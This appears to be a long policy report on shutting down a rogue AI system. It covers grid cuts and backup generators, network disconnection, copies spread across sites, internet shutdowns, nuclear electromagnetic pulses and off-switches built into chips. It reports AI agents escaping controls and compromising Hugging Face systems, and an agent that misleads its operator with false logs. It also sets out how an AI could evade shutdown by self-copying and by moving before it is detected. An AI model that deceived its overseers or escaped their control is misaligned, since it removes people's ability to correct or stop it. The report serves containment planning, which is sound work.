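Demand across PJM's territory fell by 3.8 per cent in about a minute. Power stations were then producing more electricity than customers were using, which raised the grid's frequency from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; it was allowed 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but one of its managers complained that the sites were "too sensitive" to voltage and had disconnected too early.

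Colgan and colleagues treat two such events as evidence that backup power keeps data centres running when they lose grid power. The evidence is good but indirect, because PJM and NERC measured demand on the grid, not the work done by the computers. Neither reported that the computers had stopped. The events also tested the switch to backup power more than how long it can last, since the grid was available again almost immediately.

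Cutting off many data centres together could also affect other people. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer comparing a loss of demand on this scale to a large nuclear plant starting up without warning. One 100-megawatt site accounts for about a thousandth of the demand on PJM's grid that morning, so disconnecting it should cause little trouble. But Dominion's largest cluster of data centres can draw more than 4,200 megawatts. An order to cut off the whole cluster at once would deliberately repeat the July event, and the rise in voltage might cause data centres not covered by the order to switch to backup power as well.

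Regulators are responding to this danger, not to rogue AI. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level for only the third time in its history (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to federal regulators in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). Later standards, expected in 2027, will probably require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. NERC's draft rules would also register the owners and operators of large computing sites, generally those of at least 50 megawatts. Officials could use that register to find whom to contact in an AI emergency.

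### Data centres with their own power plants

Some new data centres use the grid only as a supplement or not at all. In July 2026, Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* counted 12 US projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that rely mainly on power plants at the site. Most were not yet operating. Occam Edge, which analyses infrastructure risk for investors, left out ordinary data centres with standby generators. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites a much broader count by the research firm Cleanview, which found 59 data centres planning about 90 gigawatts of their own generation.

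A utility that disconnected one of these sites might remove only a small part of its power, or none. Cutting the rest would mean stopping the site's own turbines or their fuel. Gas-fired plants depend on a supplier, and officials can sometimes influence that supply. In New Mexico, the state's top land official rejected a pipeline meant to serve a planned data centre for Oracle. But the official was deciding on a permit before the site was running, so the case does not show that anyone could lawfully stop the gas in an emergency.

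Officials may not know what equipment a site has. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, but Occam Edge found from state records that the site was running on 60 rented, trailer-mounted turbines. In New Jersey, a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits at a data centre in Vineland, which led to a $1.1 million fine (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*). A shutdown plan based on the permits would have been wrong about the equipment at both sites.

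A data centre with its own power plant can still go offline. Axios reports that a data centre in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI's Stargate programme, went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. But authorities cannot rely on such accidents to stop a particular system at a particular time.

### A timeline for one site

Suppose a utility disconnects an ordinary data centre with batteries and diesel generators, and nobody at the site intervenes. Published accounts suggest roughly this sequence:

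| Time since the cut | What powers the computers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a second | Batteries | NERC says they take over instantly; Occam Edge says in under a second |
| Seconds to minutes | Batteries, then generators | The batteries last long enough for the generators to start |
| 30 minutes | Generators | By this point in July 2026, sites had chosen to return to the grid; here they could not |
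| Several hours | Generators | In July 2024, about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours |
| 24 hours | Generators, if they have enough fuel | Axios reports that a Virginia site used backup diesel while its turbines were out of service for 24 hours |
| Later | Generators or nothing | Depends on stored fuel, deliveries and breakdowns |

The 24-hour figure comes from one fairly small site and is not a typical limit. The Virginia site stopped using its diesel generators when the turbines came back, and Axios does not say how much fuel was left. Another site might run out of fuel sooner, or keep going for days with regular deliveries.

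On this timeline, a power cut at noon on Monday might have no effect on the AI until Tuesday afternoon or later. If the authorities had spent that morning in court, the total delay would be longer. They could shorten it by stopping fuel deliveries, but police who controlled the gate could probably also enter the building and have the generators switched off. The grid cut would then mainly prevent the site from returning to its normal supply.

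Grid operators can get faster results from customers who have agreed in advance to reduce their demand. During the heatwave on 3 July 2026, PJM (2026) called on such customers with lead times of 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. Even these arrangements take at least half an hour. A customer may also be able to comply by starting a generator, since the requirement is only to use less power from the grid.

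### Disconnecting the network

A data centre with good backup power can keep an AI running after the grid supply is cut, until its fuel runs out. Cutting the network is more urgent at such a site because it can stop the AI from acting on the outside world, or sending itself to another data centre, in the meantime.

The building's operator is in the best position to cut power and network connections. Its staff can unplug one customer's machines and leave the others connected, if they know which machines are involved. In the colocation centre that Colgan and colleagues describe, the operator should know which equipment the firm leases, even if it knows nothing about the agent running there.

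Without the operator's help, authorities would have to cut a data centre's network connections from outside. Large data centres buy connections from several carriers so that one broken cable does not take them offline. Authorities would have to order each carrier to find and close the right connection, and Colgan and colleagues point out that missing even one would be a problem. Jamming a drone that can use several radio bands is similarly difficult, although a carrier at least knows who its customers are.

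Cutting the network connection outside the building would normally disconnect every tenant, but it is still more selective than jamming, which can affect aircraft and phones far from the target. The cut may also lock out the engineers who manage the machines remotely, so an orderly shutdown afterwards would require someone to be in the building before the connection was cut.

Like a power cut, disconnection leaves the agent's credentials valid, and programs it placed on other computers may keep running. The owners of the affected systems need a warning at about the same time as the cut. If they don't know which accounts the agent created, they may have to replace many that were never compromised.

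### An operator's shutdown compared with an outside cut

Even a cooperative operator cannot shut down a powerful AI system with a single switch. These systems run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, so companies are building several layers of defence to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and remove the computing resources they use. OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its goal is to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Procedures that act without waiting for a person will also sometimes stop systems that were doing nothing wrong.

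Operators already have some of the tools they would need to shut down an AI system. A program called a scheduler assigns work to the chips in a large data centre and can withdraw it. Google uses its schedulers to limit or postpone AI work when utilities need to reduce demand, under agreements that cover a gigawatt, according to Occam Edge. Meta has deliberately cut the power to large groups of working data centres to test whether its services would recover. These companies were interrupting their own software, often with notice, and the software was not interfering. Their experience shows that they can stop part of a data centre without wrecking the rest, but not that they could do so while an AI was interfering.

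| | Shutdown by the operator | Grid cut ordered from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Possibly minutes, once the operator decides to act | Time to obtain authority, then as long as the backup lasts |
| Precision | One program, one customer or the whole building | The whole building, and perhaps neighbours on the same line |
| Other customers | Can receive a warning, save their work or move it elsewhere | May lose service abruptly when the backup fails |
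| Effect on the grid | Demand can fall gradually | Demand falls at once, which matters if many sites are involved |
| Main requirement | A willing operator in control of its own systems | Legal authority and a way to stop the backup power |

The other customers may include organisations that the public depends on. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. A cut that would have inconvenienced office workers a few years ago might now affect a utility or a hospital. The government may also be a customer. In June 2026, the Department of Defense called an xAI data centre with its own gas plant critical to national security, and revealed that the military had used xAI's Grok model in the Iran war (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine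 lawsuit*). Officials who wanted to shut down such a site might face opposition from another part of the government.

A shutdown by the operator is better than a grid cut in nearly every respect and makes one unnecessary, but it requires the operator's cooperation. If the operator refuses, cutting grid power achieves little by itself because the backup generators start. A grid cut is most useful when, for example, police have entered the building and need to keep the power off, or the backup equipment has already failed. Colgan and colleagues therefore put more weight on a court order compelling the operator to act than on having the utility cut the power.

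### What remains after the power goes off

If the backup batteries and generators run out, the computers stop. They lose everything in working memory, including any part of an agent's current task that it had not saved. The model weights survive because they are kept on storage drives, which hold their contents without electricity. A restart can therefore bring the system back, so a power cut counts as an "upset" in the terms used for microwave weapons.

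AI developers have worked hard to make such restarts easy. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Training programs regularly save their progress, and Meta's automated recovery kept the system doing useful training more than 90 per cent of the time. Nearly all of those interruptions came from routine hardware and software faults, so they are weak evidence of how long a whole building would take to recover from a blackout. They do show that a power cut need not destroy the model or much of the work.

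Software that restarts interrupted jobs could also restart a rogue agent when power returns. Before restoring power, responders would need to make sure that the affected machines stay disconnected from the network and that the agent's programs can't restart. If many sites were involved, they would also have to coordinate with the grid operator, because NERC warns that a large amount of demand returning in an uncontrolled way can cause further problems.

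Responders could remove the drives that hold the weights and keep them as evidence, which would let the building's other customers resume work sooner. In a colocation centre, they would need to know which drives belonged to the firm whose agent had gone out of control. Erasing the weights would prevent a restart from those drives, but it would destroy evidence and would not affect a copy already running elsewhere.

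## Models that are copied, distributed or run on private hardware

Cutting off one building stops a model only if no other machine can take over its work. A company that sells access to a model may run it in several data centres, partly so that losing one doesn't interrupt the service. Other models run on hardware that the developer can't reach. The effect of a shutdown therefore depends on who holds the weights and who controls the machines.

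| Arrangement | Who could stop it | What they could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model served from several data centres | The developer, or every cloud company it uses | Stolen weights; programs an agent has left on other people's computers |
| Model licensed to another firm | The firm, or the company that houses its machines | Copies the firm doesn't know about |
| Openly published model on private machines | Each owner, on their own machine | Everyone else's copies |
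| Training spread over many sites | The company that owns the sites, or whoever runs the services that participants share | Versions of the model that people have already downloaded |

### A commercial model in several data centres

In March 2026, drone strikes in the Persian Gulf showed what happens when a cloud service loses whole sites. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into zones, and its region in the United Arab Emirates had three. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region do not share generators or cooling equipment, and AWS plans for them to draw power from separate substations.

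AWS (2026) reported in its public service log that objects struck a data centre in the first zone on 1 March and started a fire. The fire department shut off both the main power and the generators, so the generators could not take over as they would after an ordinary grid cut. Within about three hours, most AWS services had redirected their traffic to the other two zones. The main storage service kept working normally because AWS had designed it to survive the loss of any one zone. Customers who had spread their programs across the zones were unaffected.

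About 17 hours after the first reports, a second zone began to fail. Many storage requests then failed, and customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, although AWS expected machines already running in the third zone to continue. AWS later confirmed that drones, which Fortune (2026) identified as Iranian, had hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that standard cloud backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

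AWS urged customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia. In September it announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone. It also could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region, where the damage had spread across several zones, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). By then most UAE customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

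These customers ran ordinary business software and had help from AWS, which a rogue AI presumably would not get. But physical damage to several data centres did not put most of them out of operation permanently. A lawful power cut at one of a commercial model's sites would be far less drastic and would probably do less.

A developer that still controls its own systems can withdraw the model from every site at once, including those abroad. Cloud companies could instead close the developer's accounts, but every company the developer uses would have to act.

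### A model licensed to another firm

A developer can also license its weights to another company, which then runs the model itself, as in the scenario from Colgan and colleagues. In that scenario, the developer might want to stop the agent but be unable to. The company running the agent could stop it, but doesn't know that anything is wrong because it has been misled by the false logs.

The developer could sue the firm or stop sending it updates, but neither would halt a model already running. A licence could require the firm to report where it keeps every copy and to name someone who can shut them down at any hour. That would save investigators time, but it would not reveal copies the agent had made without the firm's knowledge. The scenario is hypothetical, and there seems to be no public count of firms that hold the weights of a leading closed model on such terms.

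### An openly published model on private machines

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer can take down the download page, but people who already have the file keep it. Nobody can switch off every machine running the model, because each owner controls only their own.

The hardware needed to run an open-weight model depends mainly on its number of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Marin, which developers are training in public view, has 535 billion parameters, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The first stage of its training was due to end on 1 December 2026. DeepSeek-V3, an older Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion.

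At one byte per parameter, a common format for running a model, Marin's weights would take up 535 gigabytes and DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes. Either model would fit on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which has about 1,440 gigabytes of chip memory. Further compression can halve the memory needed, with some loss of quality. Marin uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text it processes, which reduces the computation but not the memory. These are minimum estimates, and serving many users or handling long tasks takes more memory.

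A server of that kind draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load. NERC's proposed register would omit a lone server in an office, because its usual threshold is 50 megawatts, enough to run about 3,500 of them, not counting cooling. Some researchers propose building shutdown controls into AI chips, and these might also work on private machines.

However, stopping a rogue agent doesn't require stopping every copy of the model it uses. Thousands of people may run the same weights for harmless purposes, and their copies have none of the agent's memory, credentials or instructions. Investigators who find the agent's machines and revoke its credentials may end that threat while the model remains available to everyone. But they can't prevent somebody from setting up a similar agent with the same weights.

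### Training spread over many sites

Sites that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates, which gives authorities more connections to cut than when each site runs its own copy. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes one company linking its own data centres from volunteers training over the internet with no central point of control.

Large companies can already link distant sites with little loss of speed. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96 per cent of its single-site speed. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google method for making training survive the loss of a site. It divides the chips into groups that work mostly on their own and exchange updates as they go. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. When the researchers deliberately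 caused failures, training continued after whole groups dropped out, and the groups rejoined when they recovered.

Google designed this method for hardware faults, but it should handle a power cut at one site in much the same way. An authority that could reach only one of the four regions might merely slow the training, though Google's managers could stop it entirely.

The largest published training run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants helped to train it. On average, about 17 contributed at a time, and the organisers expected each to have at least eight B200 chips. The system kept spare participants ready to quickly replace anyone who left, so cutting off one participant would have had almost no effect.

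But the participants depended on a few shared services. They exchanged updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and a program called a validator decided which updates to accept. If Cloudflare had closed the storage accounts or the validator had stopped, training would probably have halted until the organisers found a substitute. SpaceX could similarly cut off the Russian drones that used Starlink. Nobody could now recall the model itself, because the developers have published the finished weights and versions saved during training.

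*Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run that needed less specialised equipment. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on machines that mostly used consumer graphics chips. Each machine held only part of the model, so no participant had the complete weights. This makes the model harder to copy. It also means that shutting down every machine holding a particular part could interrupt the whole run.

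Training over the internet remains far behind training at the largest companies. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated that the biggest internet-based runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not narrow the gap much. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token of training text, it took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs. Its test scores are broadly similar to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

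The gap is narrowing, though. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train models over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips this decade. It still expects better chips and more efficient methods to keep the networks' models from falling too far behind.

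### The chance of stopping every copy

If responders try to shut down *n* copies of a model, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99 independently of the others, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.99ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance that all stop | Average number still running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10 |

This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the success rate for a real shutdown and the attempts would not be independent. Copies in the same building share a power supply, for example. The number of separate things responders have to shut down therefore matters more than the number of copies. If the 1,000 copies ran in ten data centres and responders had a 0.99 chance of shutting down each data centre, they would stop every copy with probability 0.90. If all the copies depended on one account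 that the developer could close with the same reliability, the probability would be 0.99.

Shared failures can also work against the responders. A search that can't detect private servers will miss all of them, however many times responders repeat it. If every data-centre operator waits for the same court order, one delay leaves every copy running. Cloud companies also try to prevent a single fault from affecting many sites, so responders are less likely to find a fault that stops everything. AWS, for instance, updates its zones at different times so that a faulty update doesn't affect them all at once.

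### Acting before the system can move

A shutdown also has to happen in time. If the system can move to other machines, responders need to satisfy this condition:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to shut down < time the system needs to resume elsewhere**

The time needed to shut the system down and the time it needs to resume elsewhere are both measured from the moment it starts to move. Suppose the system needs six hours to resume, and staff take two hours to notice the move and another hour to decide. An operator who can stop the machines in ten minutes finishes after 3 hours and 10 minutes, which is soon enough. If officials cut grid power but generators keep the machines running for 24 hours, the shutdown takes 27 hours in total, and it would be too late even if they had decided instantly.

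Detection may be the longest step. In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the agent breaks into organisations for several weeks before anyone discovers it. An agent that started to move during those weeks could probably finish before anyone began discussing a shutdown.

How quickly an AI system can resume elsewhere depends on whether it can get suitable chips and how much data it has to transfer. Sending a 535-gigabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour. An open-weight model may already be on the new machine. Researchers have begun to evaluate whether AI agents can copy themselves to other machines. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device.

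If another copy is already running, the time to resume is zero, so responders would have to stop all the sites at nearly the same time. If the system has not yet moved, they can gain time by cutting its network connection first. The operator can also limit in advance how fast data may leave the building.

### What a partial shutdown can achieve

A shutdown that misses some copies may still be worthwhile. If responders had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 1,000 copies, they would almost certainly miss some, but the average of ten left running could do only about 1 per cent of the work of the original 1,000. If the system was attacking hundreds of organisations at once, that reduction could give defenders time to repair their networks. It would help much less if one copy could do the damage alone, for example by publishing stolen files.

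The strongest models still depend on large sites that are hard to hide. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI expects developers to build data centres that use several gigawatts before they spread training over many locations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes centralised training as easy to detect and controlled by a few organisations. Closing the largest sites could therefore delay the next generation of models, even if it did not stop every copy of the current one.

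A system forced out of one site would also need computing capacity at another. After the first UAE zone failed, AWS warned customers that they might wait longer for machines in the other two because so many people were moving there. A rogue AI would face the same competition for chips and might need a way to pay for them.

Even the largest data centres each hold less than 2 per cent of the world's AI chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the total at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, and the largest data centres at about 300,000 each. Most of the other chips would be busy or inaccessible to the AI system, but one copy might need very few of them to keep running.

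The case for partial shutdowns is therefore stronger for training, which needs thousands of chips working together, than for running a trained model, which may need only one server. The case also depends on the system being unable to replace the copies it loses. A rogue AI that could keep obtaining chips might recover from a shutdown that stopped 99 per cent of its copies, much as Ukraine kept up its attacks despite losing most of the drones.

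## Shutting down the internet or using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse

Two proposals for stopping an AI system that has spread worldwide do not require finding each copy. One is to shut down the internet so that the copies can no longer spread or work together. The other is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulses disable computers and power grids over wide areas. Vermeer (2025) assessed both for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* and found neither reliable.

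Vermeer considered only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He left out microwave weapons because a first look suggested they would be hard to scale up globally. He also left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres. His conclusions therefore apply to an extreme case in which a rogue AI is running in many countries, or soon will be, and is about to cause a catastrophe.

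### How a nuclear pulse affects a computer

Radiation from a nuclear explosion high above the ground knocks electrons out of air molecules, and these electrons produce a powerful radio pulse as they move through the Earth's magnetic field (Humphreys, 2022, *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats*). This early part of the pulse lasts a tiny fraction of a second and is the main danger to electronics. A weaker part resembling lightning follows. The last part can continue for minutes and drives currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat transformers or make the grid's voltage collapse.

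The usual benchmark for the early pulse at its strongest is 50,000 volts per metre. Vermeer uses it to work out the voltage in a conductor one centimetre long:

**50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts**

A computer chip normally runs on about one volt, and Vermeer writes that 500 volts could permanently damage small components connected to the conductor. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, so the same conductor inside would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry give less protection. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against the pulse, but the amount of protection varies widely.

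Longer cables pick up a larger surge from the pulse. *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008), a report by the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study the threat, found that in a model of a small office network, a 200-foot cable would carry about seven times the surge of a 25-foot one. Optical fibre does not pick up the surge, but the electronics at each end might still fail.

The benchmark is close to a worst case. According to Vermeer, most of the area under an explosion would receive less than half the peak strength. Humphreys reports that the US Energy Department adopted the benchmark in 2021 but warned that tests at that level might be twice as strong as the threat it expected.

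Few data centres seem to have prepared for a pulse. CISA's *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019) recommend housing critical computers in racks, rooms or buildings with shielding that weakens the field at least thirtyfold. According to the Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers*, many operators have overlooked the risk and taken no protective measures. Vermeer thinks the ordinary materials and design of large computing sites may shield them fairly well anyway. Both could be right, because a metal wall blocks the field even if it wasn't built for that purpose, but a power cable running through the wall can carry a surge inside.

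### What tests have found

The only direct evidence of a nuclear pulse's effects is more than 60 years old. In 1962, an American nuclear test in space knocked out 36 strings of streetlights and set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, 900 miles away, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. Soviet tests in the same period reportedly damaged communications and power supplies. A treaty ended such tests in 1963, before modern data centres existed.

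Researchers have relied on simulators since then. The EMP Commission exposed industrial control systems to a simulated pulse, and every one failed in some way. It also tested telecommunications equipment, including servers, network switches and routers. Some of it restarted by itself, and some needed a new part, such as a network card. In the terms used for microwave weapons, the first result is called upset and the second is called damage. Neither would necessarily destroy an AI model, because a server with a burnt-out network card may still have the model's weights on its drives.

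The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit whose members account for 90 per cent of US electric utility revenue, reached a less alarming conclusion in 2019. It tested how strong a surge digital relays could withstand. These devices detect faults on power lines and disconnect the affected lines. EPRI then used a model to estimate the surges that relays across a region would receive. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a moderately powerful pulse could disrupt or damage about 5 per cent of the relays on a large regional grid's transmission lines, and a more severe one about 15 per cent. EPRI found that a blackout across several states was possible, but found no support for the belief that a pulse could black out the whole country for years.

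The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the commission found that equipment fails when a strong enough pulse reaches it, while EPRI estimated how much equipment such a pulse would reach. EPRI's estimate is more useful to anyone hoping to stop an AI, and it is discouraging. If computers failed at the same rate as relays, even a severe pulse would leave about 85% of them unaffected. But EPRI did not test computers, which might fail more or less often than relays.

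The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) disputed the findings. The task force, led by the US Air Force, commended EPRI's work but warned that the grid would not get effective protection if the government relied on the study's methods and conclusions. Utilities had an interest in a reassuring result because they helped pay for EPRI's research and would have to pay for much of the protection, though that does not make the measurements wrong.

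EPRI has since found reasons for more concern. Its *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* (2020) says that damaged electronics could seriously slow recovery from a blackout. *Assessment and Mitigation of High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Impacts on Distribution Systems*, a 2021 EPRI project description, adds that early work on local power networks showed a potential for widespread damage. The 2019 study covered only the high-voltage transmission system.

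Newer research has not settled how much would fail. Engineers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, tested communications equipment from utilities and found that devices of the same type could fail in different ways. According to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia works to protect electric grid from solar threats, nuclear detonation* (2024), products with identical specifications can differ inside, which makes it hard to generalise from a few samples. In *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids* (2023), May, Barnes and colleagues simulated 700 pulses on an invented grid to explore the range of possible outcomes. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) still described the vulnerability of the US grid as "not well known".

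### Four conditions for using a pulse

Vermeer argues that a pulse would make sense only if four conditions all held, which he thinks may be extremely unlikely.

The pulse would have to disable enough of the computers the AI was using, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out whether it would without setting off a real one. A pulse that left the computers working might still bring down the grid, but data centres have backup generators. The pulse might also damage the generators' electronic controls, though nobody could count on that at every site.

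The United States would also need enough weapons. In a rough example, Vermeer assumes that each explosion is effective over 100,000 square kilometres and that the AI's computers are scattered over a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres. Covering that area would take about 150 explosions. Far fewer might be enough if officials knew which buildings to hit, but he points out that cutting the power to those buildings would then probably be better.

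The pulse would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight it. The EMP Commission modelled telephone service in the eastern United States after a pulse and found that only about 4 per cent of calls would get through at first in the worst-affected area. Service would take about ten days to recover, assuming no long power cuts. These figures are dated because the telephone network has changed a great deal since 2008. Responders would still need to communicate, though, while they looked for surviving copies of the AI. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover before people did, in which case Vermeer warns that attacking would be "extremely counterproductive".

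Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. They would see American nuclear weapons exploding above their territory and their electronics failing, which would look like the start of a nuclear attack. The United States could try to explain its intentions and get their agreement beforehand. But that would take time, and the main attraction of a pulse is that one country could use it quickly and on its own.

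### Three ways to shut down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from making more copies and to prevent existing ones from coordinating, but it would not destroy any copies. The internet consists of many separately owned networks with no central switch, so Vermeer looked at three things that most of those networks depend on.

| What would stop | Who would have to act | What might keep working |
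|---|---|---|
| Routing, in which networks tell one another which addresses they can reach | Nearly all of the largest network companies, at the same time | Smaller and private networks that set up their own routes |
| The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run its central "root" servers | Numerical addresses, and copies of the directory stored elsewhere |
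| Physical links, such as undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Private cables, satellites and connections within each country |

Stopping routing would disrupt the most traffic, but the US government would need control of companies that are mostly based abroad, and there is no official list of the most important ones. Other networks monitor routing for sudden changes and might automatically reverse or filter them.

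The domain name system looks easier to shut down, because nine of the 12 organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep their own copies of the directory, so Vermeer expects most lookups to keep working for about a day. Even after that, a computer that already has another's numerical address can connect without the name. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem", so losing it would cause people much more trouble than software.

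Shutting down the global domain name system might stop a fairly simple AI agent, since many ordinary agents use domain names. But the shutdown would be worth considering only against an AI so capable that it could probably operate without domain names.

Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to matter. More than 1,000 internet exchange points are active, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. A few exchange points carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so shutting down those and the main cables could slow the internet badly without stopping it.

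Slowing the internet would do more to stop the AI from spreading than to stop its copies from coordinating. At a hundredth of its normal speed, a connection that could send a large model's weights in an hour or so would need about five days, which might give responders time to find the destination. This delay would not help if the weights were already there. An instruction to a running copy may be only a few kilobytes, so it would still arrive almost at once.

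All three shutdowns leave the AI in place. Responders would then have to find and remove it without using the internet themselves.

### What national shutdowns left connected

Several governments have shut down the internet within their own borders. This is much easier than a worldwide shutdown because a government licenses its local providers and can order all of them to cut service.

During mass protests in January 2011, Egypt made nearly all of its internet providers disconnect overnight. One smaller provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for several more days. Some Egyptians got online by dialling foreign providers over ordinary telephone lines. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that five days without service cost at least $90 million. That figure excluded losses in other industries, such as call centres and online shopping.

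Iran cut most of its foreign connections for about a week during protests in November 2019. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at around 5 per cent of its usual level. Iran's domestic network kept many banking and government services available, but an AI running on a server inside the country could have used that network too. Keeping essential services online makes a shutdown less damaging to the public, but it may also leave an AI with a working network and valuable systems to attack.

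Both governments wanted to stop protesters from organising and the outside world from watching, and they could do this by cutting off most people. A shutdown meant to contain an AI might fail if the AI could use even one surviving provider or telephone line. Blocking those last connections would also cut off the services the authorities had chosen to spare.

The losses can spread well beyond websites. According to the EMP Commission, a single accidental cable cut near New York in 1991 blocked 60 per cent of calls into and out of the city and disabled air traffic control from Washington to Boston. Few people had realised how much depended on that cable. A global shutdown would reveal similar unknown dependencies in many countries at once, so the damage would be hard to predict.

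### Preparation and prevention

Vermeer also considered releasing software to fight the rogue AI. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. The other, which he calls "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it. The owners of hunter/killer AI could run it in large data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown. But they remain highly speculative, and software independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control. Hunter/killer AI would also need a network to reach the infected machines, so responders might have to delay any internet shutdown until it had finished.

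Overall, he concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and he puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and planning for one. The paper is preliminary and contains no new tests, and several of its judgements depend on how capable the AI is, which nobody can know beforehand. But the available evidence mostly supports him. Tests have left it uncertain how a pulse would affect computers, and even governments with power over their own internet providers have left some connections open.

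Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) similarly described the world as "woefully unprepared" for the worst risks from AI. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

Preparation could also make less destructive measures possible. Vermeer set aside anything that required long negotiations, because a crisis would leave no time for them. Governments that had already agreed on a plan could each act within their own territory, for example by isolating data centres and warning the owners of affected networks. They would still have to find the copies, but they would not have to black out a continent or risk nuclear war to stop them.

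## Building a shutdown mechanism into AI chips

A shutdown mechanism built into AI chips would avoid some of the faults of an outside attack. A nuclear pulse affects whatever is in range, and a power cut works only after someone has found the building and dealt with its generators. A chip could instead be designed to need regular permission to run, wherever it was, and authorities could withhold permission from selected chips. However, the most secure designs have not been built, and they would work only in new chips. The US bill closest to becoming law is about tracing smuggled chips, not switching them off.

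### Licences that run out

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work. The chip then shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another licence. The licence resembles the permission signals used in some machines, but it covers a number of calculations instead of a length of time.

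Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would sit throughout each chip, and each would control a simple operation that the chip cannot do without. They would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and prevents its operation from running.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, the body that grants permission.
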